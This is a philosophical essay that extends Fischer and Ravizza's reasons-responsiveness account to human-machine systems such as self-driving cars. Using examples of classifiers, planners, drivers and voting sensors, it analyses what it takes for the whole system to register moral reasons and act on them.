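# Receptivity and reactivity to reasons as counterfactual tests of a whole human-machine system

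## Reasons-responsiveness and its extension from persons to human-machine systems

A process is reasons-responsive if it would register and act on reasons in a range of possible scenarios. The notion comes from the philosophy of free will. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made it central to their account of the control a person must have over an action to be morally responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extended the notion to weapons and vehicles that do part of their work without human intervention. They asked under what conditions humans remain in control of a human-machine system, meaning the people, machines, interfaces and rules that together produce an outcome.

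The test is counterfactual for both persons and human-machine systems. A car that stops in front of a pedestrian may have stopped because of her, or because a sensor happened to fail at that moment. The stop looks the same either way, so to tell the cases apart one has to ask what the car would have done if the road had been empty, or if the pedestrian had been two metres to the left.

### Guidance control

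Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes determined it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places them among the compatibilists who deny that responsibility depends on the freedom to do otherwise. They therefore need to explain control in another way, since most people first think of it as the ability to have done something else.

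Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains the alternative with two drivers. One of them turns right in a car that works properly, and could have turned left. The other does exactly the same, but his steering has a fault he knows nothing about: had he tried to go any other way, the car would have veered right, along the very path it actually takes. He never tries, so the fault never comes into play. He lacks what Fischer calls regulative control, the power to send the car elsewhere. Yet he guides the car to the right just as the driver of the sound car does, and quite unlike someone who jerks the wheel in a seizure. This is guidance control, and Fischer holds that responsibility requires no other kind. (One might reply that the unlucky driver could at least have *tried* to turn left; Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments, with a hidden device that would step in at the first sign of wavering,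 aim to remove even that.)

If a fault that never came into play makes no difference to the driver's responsibility, that responsibility must depend on the process that actually ran. Fischer and Ravizza call this process the mechanism, by which Fischer says he means little more than the "way" the action came about. When a person deliberates normally while an idle device sits in his brain, the mechanism is ordinary practical reasoning. If we asked what he would do with the device switched on, we would learn about the device instead of his reasoning. Fischer and Ravizza therefore hold the actual mechanism fixed and vary everything else.

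A view on which only the actual process matters can consistently appeal to other scenarios, because some properties of actual things consist in what those things would do. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile now, but explaining its fragility requires describing falls that never happen. Fischer (2012), in *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence*, makes the same point about actions: other possible worlds help to analyse the dispositions of the actual sequence of events. They are evidence of what the mechanism is like, not options that were open to the agent.

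Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the case of an agoraphobic who stays indoors while someone in the street needs help that he could safely give. A lazy neighbour stays indoors too, and both men may admit that they ought to go out. They differ in what each man's way of deciding would lead him to do if the reasons were stronger or of another kind.

Carolina Sartorio has objected that reasons-responsiveness concerns what happens in other possible worlds, so it cannot be part of the actual sequence of events and therefore cannot ground responsibility for it. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* replies, drawing on David Lewis's view of causal explanation, that saying a mechanism was responsive gives information about the causal history of the action. That seems right at least for machines, since an investigator who learns that the brakes would have stayed off on an empty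 road has learned something about why they came on.

### Strong, weak and moderate

Responsiveness consists of receptivity, the capacity to register the reasons there are, and reactivity, the capacity to act on a registered reason. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish grades of responsiveness that involve both capacities. All the grades refer to a sufficient reason, which is one strong enough, all things considered, to justify acting otherwise.

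- **Strong reasons-responsiveness:** if there were sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same mechanism were at work, the agent would register the reason, choose accordingly and do otherwise.
- **Weak reasons-responsiveness:** there is at least one possible scenario in which the same mechanism is at work, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent does otherwise for that reason.
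- **Moderate reasons-responsiveness:** across scenarios, the agent's hits and misses in registering sufficient reasons form an intelligible pattern that includes some moral reasons (regular receptivity), and in at least one scenario the agent acts on such a reason (weak reactivity).

Strong responsiveness is too demanding as a condition of responsibility. A thief who knows she has sufficient reason not to steal, but steals anyway, fails it because the same mechanism was operating and she did not do otherwise. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, she would be excused, along with almost everyone who knowingly does wrong. Weak responsiveness is too permissive, because a single scenario can satisfy it. Someone would count as in control even if only one sufficient reason, in one outlandish situation, would move them and they would not recognize any other reason of the same kind.

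Moderate reasons-responsiveness is in effect weak reasons-responsiveness with a stricter requirement on receptivity. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book that went online in 2012, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) explicitly set a stricter standard for receptivity than for reactivity. The asymmetry rests on their claim that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason can react to any. Alfred Mele doubted early on that so little reactivity could be enough. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) kept both standards and reminded him that someone can be responsible for an act without deserving blame for it.

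*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) summarizes the account: a person exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The word "own" expresses the ownership condition, which excludes people whom others have brainwashed or secretly manipulated. Guidance control is only the control part of responsibility, which also has an epistemic part concerning what the agent knew.

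### From a person to a system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven came to this theory from a policy debate. Many governments, scholars and campaigners had agreed that autonomous weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed account of what that meant. Putting a human in the loop was not enough, since the human's only task might be to press a button whenever a light goes on. The debate lacked a theory of control demanding enough to support responsibility, and guidance control looked like one.

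Their argument for the transfer draws on an influential school in cognitive science and philosophy. Fischer and Ravizza locate the mechanism inside an individual mind or brain, but this school holds that minds extend further. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, for example, argued in 1998 that a notebook on which a forgetful man constantly relies can count as part of his memory. If minds extend in this way, control may also extend over artefacts and engineering systems. And if an autonomous weapon is part of the mechanism through which people act in the world, the conditions for guidance control can apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines.

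The argument may not need the contested premise about extended minds. If "mechanism" just means the way an action came about, then the mechanism of an action that a person carries out through a machine includes the machine, wherever the mind ends. The problem is that, in the definitions above, the same agent both registers the reason and chooses. The man with the notebook is one agent, but a weapon system has programmers, commanders and operators, and nothing in the extended-mind thesis merges them into a single agent who could do both. Anyone who applies the definitions to the system has to say what takes the agent's place.

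Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven keep the definitions but redescribe reasons-responsiveness using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, an analogy that Fischer himself had drawn in *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* (1987). Nozick's theory addresses cases in which someone has a true and well-founded belief but still does not know. In their example, a viewer of the Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal leaves the room for a coffee. Rain interrupts play, and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final between the same two men. The viewer returns to see Federer serving for the match, turns the television off and concludes that Federer is champion. Later that day play resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

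Nozick therefore adds two requirements to true belief, both in the subjunctive, so that they concern what would happen and cannot be checked against the actual facts alone:

- if the proposition were false, the person would not believe it;
- if it were true, the person would believe it.

In the military version, an agent A uses a system or method M to find out whether there are children at a target. If there were no children there and A used M to find out, M would not believe that there were any. If there were children there and A used M to find out, M would believe that there were. The method stays fixed while the facts vary, just as Fischer and Ravizza fix the mechanism. Each conditional, though, starts with A trying to form a belief and ends with M having one. This switch would be harmless for a person using their own eyes, but here it leaves unclear whether the commander or the targeting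 software registers that children are present.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a *dual* tracking relation, in which the system keeps the human agent's beliefs in line with the relevant facts and also follows the agent's moral reasons and puts them into effect. Suppose the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, not children, and the laws of war might treat them as a legitimate target. The people in command may then have different reasons, and if they do, the system's behaviour should change to match.

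Their tracking condition requires a system under meaningful human control to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software lie in between. (A companion condition, tracing, requires at least one human involved to understand the system and their own answerability for it.) The two adverbs have no counterpart in guidance control, since a person can have a moderately reasons-responsive mechanism even if nobody can ever prove it. A responsive weapon would fail the tracking condition as it stands if nobody could show that it was responsive. This is a sensible demand to make of designers, since the paper's goal is to derive engineering requirements, but it makes the condition depend on evidence as well as on what the system is like, and the main text sets out no procedure for producing that evidence.

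A less obvious change concerns whose reasons count. Fischer and Ravizza refer to the reasons there are, whereas the tracking condition refers to the reasons of humans somewhere along the chain, including operators, designers, legislators and policy-makers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the condition can therefore be satisfied even when those reasons are bad. If a commander knowingly sends a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war on an unlawful attack, the condition is satisfied because the weapon follows her reasons. They regard meaningful human control as necessary for a good system but not sufficient. Applying the condition also requires a moral judgement about *which* human reasons are relevant, and the condition does not provide that judgement.

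### What covariation leaves out

The tracking condition requires the behaviour of the whole system, including its operators and interfaces, to covary with the moral reasons for or against an action. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to turn the theory into properties that engineers can build for. They explain covariation with the same example as the 2018 paper, a thermometer whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity. The example is a poor illustration of responsiveness to reasons, because in a thermometer registering the temperature and responding to it are the same event. People often register a reason and fail to act on it, and so do systems in which one component detects and another acts.

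A car shows this better than a weapon. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe one that can complete a whole trip by itself under normal circumstances, while the driver must supervise throughout and take over on request. The driver's hands may leave the wheel, and the car does not monitor whether the driver is paying attention. When it needs help it shows a visual alert and sounds a loud signal. Picture a car of this type with six relevant parts:

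| Part | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Camera | Records the road ahead |
| Classifier | Sorts what the camera records into pedestrians, vehicles and other objects |
| Planner | Chooses speed and path |
| Alert display | Calls on the driver to take over |
| Driver | Supervises, and can brake or steer at any time |
| Operator's rules | Fix where the automation may run, when the planner may brake hard and what the driver must do |

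Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road. Driving on would injure or kill her, which is a sufficient reason to brake, but the car drives on and hits her.

The classifier may have mistaken her for a shadow, leaving the planner nothing to react to, while the driver was looking at his phone. Then no part of the system registered the reason. Or the classifier may have identified her correctly and the alert sounded, but a rule reserved hard braking for the driver, who froze. Then parts of the system registered the reason, but the car did not respond to it. Covariation fails in both cases, and the tracking condition does not distinguish between them. Yet an engineer would repair different things in each case, and a court would want to question different people.

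Dual tracking's requirement on facts covers only part of receptivity, and its requirement on human reasons covers the rest along with all of reactivity. For Fischer and Ravizza, to be receptive is to recognise that a fact *counts for or against* doing something, which is more than detecting the fact. A classifier that outputs "pedestrian" has detected the pedestrian, but whether anything in the car treats her as a reason to brake is a further question. That question belongs to the second requirement, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system both to follow the human reasons and to implement them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues evidently noticed the gap between detecting a fact and recognising a reason, since the questions they say the tracking condition raises include how an AI system is to recognise moral reasons at all and whether every such system would have to be morally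 sensitive.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also drop the unequal demands on recognition and action, even before they introduce Nozick. In summarising Fischer and Ravizza, they ask for both recognising strong reasons and acting on them across "a sufficiently broad range of circumstances". Fischer and Ravizza require a range of scenarios only for recognition; for action, one scenario is enough. Nozick's conditionals strengthen the demand on action further. Read as a standard for action, "if there were reason to stop, the car would stop" has the form of *strong* responsiveness, which Fischer and Ravizza reject for persons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then soften this standard by allowing for probabilistic systems and a reasonable threshold of reliability, so whoever sets the threshold decides how strong the requirement is.

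The two-part standard can distinguish between two cars that behave identically in every possible scenario. Suppose both stop for people on foot, but neither ever stops for a person wheeling a bicycle. In one car, the classifier fails to recognise people with bicycles. In the other, the classifier always recognises them, but a rule keeps the planner from braking for them and the alert stays silent. A standard that looks at covariation alone must pass both cars or fail both, because their behaviour is the same. Under the two-part standard, if a correct label counts as registering a reason, which is a large assumption, the car with the rule has a complete pattern of receptivity and reacts in at least one scenario, so it is moderately reasons-responsive. The car with the weak classifier has a gap in its receptivity and passes only if a pattern with that gap still counts as intelligible.

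That result is a problem for simply restoring the original definitions, because the car that recognises people with bicycles and drives into them would pass more securely than the other car. The 2018 paper's emphasis on behaviour across a range of circumstances works better here, although its wording cannot be used to identify what is wrong inside either car. A system needs to be tested for both receptivity and reactivity, but the levels that Fischer and Ravizza set for persons cannot be carried over to it.

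## Receptivity: whether the system registers reasons in an intelligible pattern

The stricter standard for receptivity is a response to what Fischer and Ravizza call the problem of strange patterns. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper on autism and their theory, illustrates the problem with a shoplifter who would refrain from stealing only if a moody teenager were reading *Ham on Rye* in the café next door, which he would take as a sufficient reason not to steal. This makes him weakly reasons-responsive, but he is hardly in control of his stealing.

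An agent who recognizes one strange reason does not become more intelligible by recognizing others like it. Michael McKenna, following a remark in Fischer and Ravizza's book, imagines Edwina, who helps a man and would have refused only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap. If she would also have refused because he smelled of garlic or was singing a Beatles song, she would have three reasons for refusing instead of one, but together they would be just as perverse.

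Receptivity also requires a sensible relation between the reasons a person recognises, as two examples about ticket prices illustrate. In Todd and Tognazzini's version, someone pays $50 to hear the Los Angeles Philharmonic. She would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy the ticket, but not a price of $6 million. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, tell a similar story, modelled on one in the book. Their Eric counts $1,000 as a reason against buying a Super Bowl ticket, but not $1,001 or $5,000. They infer that Eric does not grasp the significance of the $1,000 either. Someone who understood why a price can be too high could not count $1,000 as a reason against buying and fail to count the higher prices.

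Fischer and Ravizza therefore look for a pattern. The agent must see how reasons fit together, why some are stronger than others, and that accepting one reason as sufficient commits a person to accepting a stronger one. They test for this pattern by imagining a third party who later questions the agent about what happened and what might have happened. The interview is hypothetical, and Todd and Tognazzini note that the agent only needs to be disposed to tell a story that makes sense of the pattern. For example, buying the $6 million ticket would make sense if the buyer could explain that it came with a seat on the orchestra's board.

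The interviewer has to know the agent's values and beliefs to judge such a story, but a sympathetic enough interviewer could make sense of almost anything. For example, a man who thinks lamp posts are listening to him and whispers near every one behaves in a perfectly regular way. Fischer and Ravizza guard against this by requiring that the pattern be "minimally grounded in reality" and, as McKenna points out, that the interviewer be sane and reasonable.

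They also require some of the registered reasons to be moral ones. Otherwise, a person who recognized prices and punishments as reasons, but not other people's interests, would pass the test. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues from psychopathy that at least two systems underlie receptivity. If so, receptivity has more than one component even in a single human being, and showing that someone registers one sort of reason may provide little evidence that they register another.

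### Where a system registers a reason

In all these cases, one person both sees the price and knows what it means. But in the car described earlier, the camera records an array of pixels, the classifier produces the label "pedestrian", and only the driver can understand what it would mean to hit her. There are at least three possible criteria for when the car as a whole has registered the pedestrian as a reason to brake: any component registers her, a component that can stop the car registers her, or the information reaches the component or person that determines whether the car stops.

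The answers no longer match once the details change. In one variation, the operator's rules reserve hard braking for the driver, and only hard braking will save her.

| What happens | Any component | A component able to stop the car | The point of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier takes her for a shadow, and the driver is looking at his phone | Only if pixels count | No | No |
| The classifier labels her correctly, but the alert stays silent and the driver is looking at his phone | Yes | No | No |
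| The alert sounds late, and the driver looks up and sees her at the moment of impact | Yes | Yes | No |
| The classifier misses her, and the driver sees her but expects the car to stop | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The first answer is too broad, because almost every visible pedestrian leaves some trace in the camera's data. A car with a working camera would count as receptive to nearly everything, even if the rest of the car made little use of the data. Requiring a correct label does not solve this. In the second row, the part of the system that holds the correct label is not allowed to brake hard, and the man who is allowed to brake does not know about the label.

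The second answer handles that case but doesn't account for time. The driver in the third row has the pedal under his foot and understands everything, but half a second too late. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly point out that a vehicle that warns its driver only at the last second limits his ability to respond to the danger, whatever his formal authority.

The third answer gives the right result in both rows, and it can be spelled out. A system registers a fact as a reason for an action if three things hold:

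1. some state of the system carries the fact;
2. that state reaches, in time, whatever settles whether the system performs the action;
3. at that point it counts in favour of the action, even if something else outweighs it.

For a *sufficient* reason, the last clause has to be stronger and require that the fact outweigh competing considerations. A planner that always chooses the option with the lowest cost cannot rank braking first and then choose something else, so it cannot act like the thief who knows better but steals anyway. If it ranks braking first and the car still fails to brake, the fault is either in a rule that blocks the command or in the brakes themselves, and this is a failure of reactivity.

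The definition also changes how we assess the two cars that never stop for people with bicycles. For the car with the rule, a correct label is no longer enough for a complete pattern of receptivity, because it also matters where the rule intervenes. If the rule removes the label before the planner compares its options, the people with bicycles never count in favour of braking, and this car has the same gap in its receptivity as the one with the weak classifier. If the planner ranks braking first and the rule then cancels the command, the car has registered the reason but failed to act on it. An engineer could tell which of these happened by looking at the planner's rankings.

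The rule itself seems to be a decision, made months earlier. For whatever the rule settles in advance, part of the point of decision lies with the people who wrote it, and they need general facts, such as how often people walk beside bicycles in the road. A car can fail to register a reason because its designers never learned of it.

The fourth row remains unclear because the driver has seen the woman but thinks the decision belongs to the car, although the operator's rules assign it to him. The third answer assumes that the system has a definite point of decision. A system may not have one if the people in it are wrong about how they and the software divide the work.

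### The pattern stated formally

Hold the mechanism fixed and consider every scenario in which it operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise. Write R(s) = 1 if the system registers that reason in scenario s, and R(s) = 0 if it does not. As Todd and Tognazzini set out the definition, regular receptivity requires that R(s) = 1 in some scenarios and that those scenarios form an understandable pattern. Two conditions capture most of what makes a pattern understandable in the examples so far:

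1. Order: if scenarios s and t differ only in that the reason in t is a stronger one of the same kind, then R(s) = 1 implies R(t) = 1.
2. Likeness: if s and t differ only in ways that have no bearing on the reason, then R(s) = R(t).

The ticket buyer violates order. A car would also violate order if it registered one person in the road but missed three people standing close together because their outlines merged into a shape the classifier could not label. It would violate likeness if it registered a pedestrian in a pale coat but missed her in a dark one.

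In the sense Fischer and Ravizza need, a pattern is intelligible only if someone could produce it by following the reasons. A neurologist might trace the buyer's blindness to the $6 million price to a small lesion, but the buyer's pattern would still make no sense as a response to prices. Likewise, an engineer can explain the merged outlines in a sentence, but that explanation doesn't make the pattern intelligible in this sense. The distinction matters more for machines than for people because, given enough time, somebody can find a cause for nearly every gap in a classifier. If a causal explanation were enough, hardly any machine would fail the receptivity test.

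A system can register reasons in a consistent, ordered pattern and still be wrong about the world. Suppose an error in the car's map shifts the lane by three metres, so that the car places people who are in the lane on the pavement, and people on the opposite pavement in the lane. It still treats like cases alike and stronger reasons as stronger, but it is reliably wrong about where people are. The requirement that the pattern be grounded in reality excludes this car, so a test of receptivity has to compare the system's states with the street as well as with each other.

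No actual camera satisfies the two conditions without exception, and neither does any person. Fischer and Ravizza accept this. In a footnote that Todd and Tognazzini quote, they say that everyone makes some mistakes and that it is a matter of judgement how much regularity to require. (Whether intelligibility comes in degrees is a question for later.)

Todd and Tognazzini build their counterexample on this concession. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He recognises every other person's pain as a reason not to slap that person, but inexplicably cannot recognise your pain as a reason at all. The result is unacceptable whether or not this exception leaves his pattern understandable. If it does, he has the receptivity that responsibility requires even when he slaps you, although he could not have seen what was wrong with it. If it does not, he lacks that receptivity even when he slaps someone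 else and knows that it hurts them.

A car that stops for everyone except people with bicycles raises the same dilemma. If it passes the test for receptivity, it counts as receptive even when it doesn't recognise a man wheeling a bicycle. If it fails the test, it counts as unreceptive even when it correctly registers an ordinary pedestrian.

Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs, which work differently for machines than for people. One is that Fischer and Ravizza could claim that receptivity is "all of a piece", so anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise any. This is doubtful for people and plainly false of classifiers.

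Defenders of the account could claim only that an agent who can recognize one reason can recognize others of the same type. This has some appeal when applied to people. If a friend admits that he should not have broken a promise to Jim, but says he cannot see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we naturally think he is being obstinate or lying. Todd and Tognazzini still reject the narrower claim, because one can imagine someone, Tony, who is blind to a whole type of reason, such as pain, and to no other. The claim lacks even that initial appeal when applied to a classifier. The promise-breaker seems obstinate because he has the concept of a promise, which covers the one to Jill, but nothing prevents a classifier trained on images from recognizing some reasons of a type and missing others.

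The repair they favour also requires that, in at least one scenario with the same mechanism and the *same* sufficient reason, the agent recognises that reason. Tony then lacks the required receptivity when he slaps you but has it when he slaps Jessica. For a system, this makes receptivity relative to a particular reason, which is how an accident investigator would treat it anyway, since she wants to know whether this particular car could register this particular man.

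Two difficulties remain. The first is that whether the car registers a reason depends on how the reason is described. The car registers "a person in the road" every day but never registers "a person wheeling a bicycle". The description has to be as fine as the classifier's errors, which have to be discovered. The second difficulty is that registering a reason in one scenario is a very weak requirement for a device whose output shifts with the light. On some possible evening, the classifier would probably label the man correctly by luck. When a person recognises a reason even once, this is some evidence that she understands it, but one correct label in ten thousand is no evidence that the classifier does.

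### Whom to interview

The interview in Fischer and Ravizza's account gathers answers about cases that never happened and submits them to someone who can judge whether they make sense. A short exchange can achieve much of this. Coates and Swenson describe Marcia, who is depressed and fails to collect a friend from the airport as promised. When he complains, she admits that she had good reason to come and adds that she has been letting all her friends down lately. The second remark is the informative one because it shows that she would recognise the same reason in promises she made to others.

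Nobody can answer in this way for a car, its driver and its operator together, so an investigator has to assemble the answers from several sources.

An investigator can start with the logs, which can show the states of the classifier and planner in the seconds before a collision in more detail than any human witness could give. But the logs cover only the scenario that occurred, so they correspond to Marcia's first remark and not to her second. To test other scenarios, the investigator has to alter the recorded input and run the components again. She can then observe what the components do, which is an advantage over interviewing a human, who may give too flattering an account of what they would have done.

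Specifications help with the second job. Designers use them to state what the car should register and why, so they serve the same purpose as a human interviewee's values and beliefs. A car that ignores plastic bags and brakes for cardboard boxes may look arbitrary until one reads that it is meant to treat rigid objects as dangerous. But a specification is weak evidence of what the car *does* register, just as the ticket buyer's assurance that she never overpays is weak evidence that she doesn't.

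For rules, an investigator would question the people who wrote them, but they may have moved on or forgotten. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that organisations log and report all relevant human decisions about design, use and policy, so that one can trace any consequence of the system's actions back to the decisions behind it. They concede that this is more demanding than the 2018 tracing condition. With such a record, an investigator could check whether anyone who decided to leave hard braking to the driver had considered that he might be on his phone.

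Operators can actually be interviewed, but some psychological studies illustrate a problem with asking people about hypothetical cases. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* reports an experiment by Peterson and Bowler (2000) in which autistic participants did as well as control groups on questions of the form "if this had not happened, what would have happened instead?" Participants also took a standard false-belief task, in which they had to say where a puppet thinks a ball is after another puppet has moved it. Among those who had answered the counterfactual question correctly, 44 per cent of the autistic participants passed the false-belief task, compared with 76 per cent of the typically developing controls.

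Peterson and Bowler suggested that the false-belief task requires people to come up with the counterfactual situation themselves, while the other question supplies it. When Grant, Riggs and Boucher (2004) stated the puppet's false belief outright, the autistic children did better. The paper uses these results to argue that some autistic people might meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions without being responsible for a range of actions. Experiments using stories about puppets and kittens are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The results more safely support a narrower one, that reasoning well about a situation someone has described is a different ability from bringing the situation to mind unprompted.

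An interview tests only the first ability. Any driver, asked whether a ball rolling into the road is a reason to slow down, will say yes and explain that a child may be running after it. But he didn't have to notice the ball himself, because the question mentioned it. Questioning a language model, if the system contains one, has the same defect, and a fluent answer about children and balls doesn't show that the planner gives them any weight.

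An interviewer could also test for moral reasons specifically, as psychologists do, by asking whether a harmful act would still be wrong if an authority permitted it. Someone who says yes is distinguishing morality from convention, and the same paper reports that autistic people draw this distinction at least as well as others. The planner would do badly on an equivalent test. If an engineer deleted the rule that penalizes hitting pedestrians, pedestrians would no longer affect the planner's choice of path, because they affected it only through that penalty.

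In a car of this kind, then, the recognition of moral reasons as moral comes from the driver on the spot and from the designers who set the size of the cost. The system is receptive to moral reasons only if their concern affects the decision, through the cost or through the driver's use of the pedals. The "any component" answer is too easy because it would count the system as receptive merely for having decent people in it.

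### Three sensors that disagree

Testing the components separately is not a substitute for interviewing the whole, as a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma shows. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made this puzzle central to the theory of group agents.

Suppose three sensors each report whether an object is moving and whether it is in the car's lane, and each recommends braking if, and only if, both are true. (A real car must also brake for people who stand still. The rule is only there to keep the example small.)

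| | Moving? | In lane? | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Sensor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each sensor follows the rule that the car should brake exactly when an object is moving in the lane, but the majority verdicts violate it. Two of three sensors report movement, two of three place the object in the lane, and two of three recommend driving on. An interviewer who questioned each sensor separately would get three consistent sets of answers. From the majority, she would learn that an object is moving in the lane, that this is exactly when the car should brake, and that it should not brake. The majority's answers therefore show a failure to recognize how reasons fit together, which no individual sensor's answers show.

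It also breaks the likeness condition. If two sensors instead report yes to everything and the third reports no to everything, the majority findings still add up to a moving object in the lane, but the majority verdict is now to brake. The same majority findings therefore lead to opposite verdicts.

The clash is rare enough to go unnoticed. Each sensor can give four consistent sets of answers, so three sensors can combine in 64 ways. Only six of these combinations produce the clash, and they all contain the three sets of answers in the table, differing only in which sensor gives which set.

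Designers can avoid the clash by having the sensors vote on each of the two facts and the car apply the rule to the results. The car then brakes in the situation shown in the table, although only one sensor recommended braking. If each sensor is right about each fact nine times in ten and all errors are independent, a car whose sensors vote on the facts brakes for someone walking in the lane in about 94.5 per cent of cases. A car whose sensors vote on braking itself does so in about 90.5 per cent. The six combinations account for the whole difference. If the person is walking on the pavement instead, voting on the facts causes needless braking slightly more often, in 2.7 per cent of cases against 2.3. Two cars with the same sensors can therefore differ in what they register only because one takes the vote on the facts and the other takes it on braking.

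List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected questions like these, some sets of votes will produce incomplete or inconsistent results even when each voter is consistent. This holds for any voting procedure that treats all voters alike and settles every question by the same method, using only the votes on that question. The theorem does not apply to voting on the facts, because braking is not put to a vote.

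Whether the car contradicts itself depends on how it is wired. A car that votes only on braking holds no contradiction, because nothing in it adds up the votes on movement and lane. But suppose the alert display shows the majority's view of the road while the planner receives the majority's recommendation. Then the driver and the planner get incompatible pictures of the same road, even though each of the three sensors is consistent. The driver reads that something is moving in his lane and reasonably expects the car to brake, but the planner does not brake.

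A system can be more regular than its parts, as well as less regular. If one camera misses people with bicycles, a second misses people in dark clothes, and either camera's label is enough, the pair misses only people in dark clothes with bicycles.

### Fragmented agents and compatible representations

The philosopher John Davenport doubts that moderate reasons-responsiveness, as an account of persons, gives enough weight to how a self can fragment over time. He reads it as a model of moral sanity, which he thinks requires some minimum of narrative unity in a person's plans and projects. Someone whose projects do not connect from one month to the next may be less competent, even if she is largely responsive to reasons.

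Fischer and Ravizza could reply that unity over time is part of the ownership condition, which would leave receptivity as it is. In answering another critic, Michael Bratman, they insisted that responsibility is historical, because it requires the agent to have already gone through a process of taking responsibility. This reply answers only part of the worry, since a person can have taken responsibility for the way she makes decisions and still lose track of what she decided last week.

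Something must persist over time for a car to register a reason at all, though it would be a mistake to require narrative unity of a car, which has no life story. A classifier might label the same figure "pedestrian", then "bicycle", then "unknown object", while a planner restarts its prediction of the figure's path with every new label. Some component registers something at each instant, but the planner never has one reason for long enough to compare braking with driving on. The same can happen among people, when a remote operator notices workers on the carriageway and her shift ends before she tells her successor. Davenport's objection arguably has more force against human-machine systems than against persons, because people usually remember a reason across such gaps, while a system has memory only where someone has provided it.

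As a possible remedy, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that the humans and AI components in a system should have "mutually compatible representations" of the tasks, who does what, the surroundings, and each other's abilities and limits. These representations should include the human reasons that matter in the setting, and both sides should update them as those reasons change. In their example of a failure, the driver thinks the car is in control while the car treats the driver as in control. This is the unclear case in the fourth row of the earlier table, except that the car is also mistaken. Each treats the decision as the other's, so neither uses information about the pedestrian to decide what to do. Agreement about who is in control is therefore part of what gives the system a point of decision.

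The proposal requires designers to choose how much the car should represent. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask whether a pedestrian's position and movement are enough, or whether the car also needs her height, age and intentions. The choice affects which reasons the system can register. A driver who sees a small child on the kerb has a reason to slow down that he would not have for an adult standing in the same place. If the car represents both as a point with a velocity, its planner cannot take that reason into account. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also suggest that a machine might use its own behaviour to probe whether the human is aware of what it is about to do before it commits to the action.

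Compatible representations do not by themselves make the system receptive to reasons. A driver and a car can both represent the car as in charge and the road as clear, and both can be wrong about the road. Too much agreement may do harm, since a driver who adopts the car's representation of the road can no longer check it independently. Compatible representations need not be identical, however. The driver's and the car's must agree on who brakes, but it is useful if they can differ on whether someone is in the road, provided that the difference is communicated to whichever of them has to decide.

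## Reactivity: whether the system acts on the reasons it registers

Reactivity concerns the step from registering a reason to acting on it. A car whose planner ranks braking for a pedestrian above every other option may still drive on if a rule cancels the command, the brakes fail, or the driver freezes when only he is allowed to brake hard.

Fischer and Ravizza require very little reactivity. In Todd and Tognazzini's account of the definition, weak reactivity adds to receptivity only the condition that, in some scenario where the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent chooses and does otherwise for that reason. The reason need not be moral. A shoplifter who understands that theft harms shopkeepers, but would never refrain on their account, is reactive enough if the prospect of prison would stop him.

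### Why one reaction is enough for a person

Part of the explanation is fairness. Todd and Tognazzini ask how anyone could fairly blame a person who had no way of recognising the reason against what he did. Someone who recognised the reason and went ahead anyway can't object to blame on that ground. If responsibility required people to act on most of the reasons they recognise, a habitual thief would have a better excuse than an occasional one.

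This explains why the standard has to be low. It doesn't explain why a reaction in some other scenario should tell us anything about the reason that the agent actually ignored. For that, Fischer and Ravizza rely on their claim that reactivity is "all of a piece". The argument seems to go like this:

1. In some scenario, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it.
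2. So this kind of mechanism can turn a recognised reason into a choice and then into behaviour.
3. That capacity is general. Working out what counts as a reason, and how much it counts, belongs to receptivity, and the job that remains is the same whatever the reason is.
4. So the mechanism can also turn the *actual* reason into action.
5. An agent who recognised the actual reason and ignored it therefore had the capacity to act on it and did not use it.

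Fischer and Ravizza assert that the fourth step follows from the first. This inference appears to need the third step, which is the doubtful one. Todd and Tognazzini point out that the third step makes local gaps in reactivity impossible. On that premise, a person could be blind to one man's pain and nobody else's, but could not recognise everyone's pain and be unable to act on one man's alone. Derk Pereboom, Michael McKenna and Gary Watson have all criticised the claim.

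Ordinary life seems to contain such gaps. A man gives up salt the day his doctor tells him to, but smokes for another twenty years against the same doctor's advice. A defender would say that he *can* give up smoking and merely finds it much harder. That may be right, but then a person "can" do something even when it is very hard for him.

### The man who would leave only for a fire

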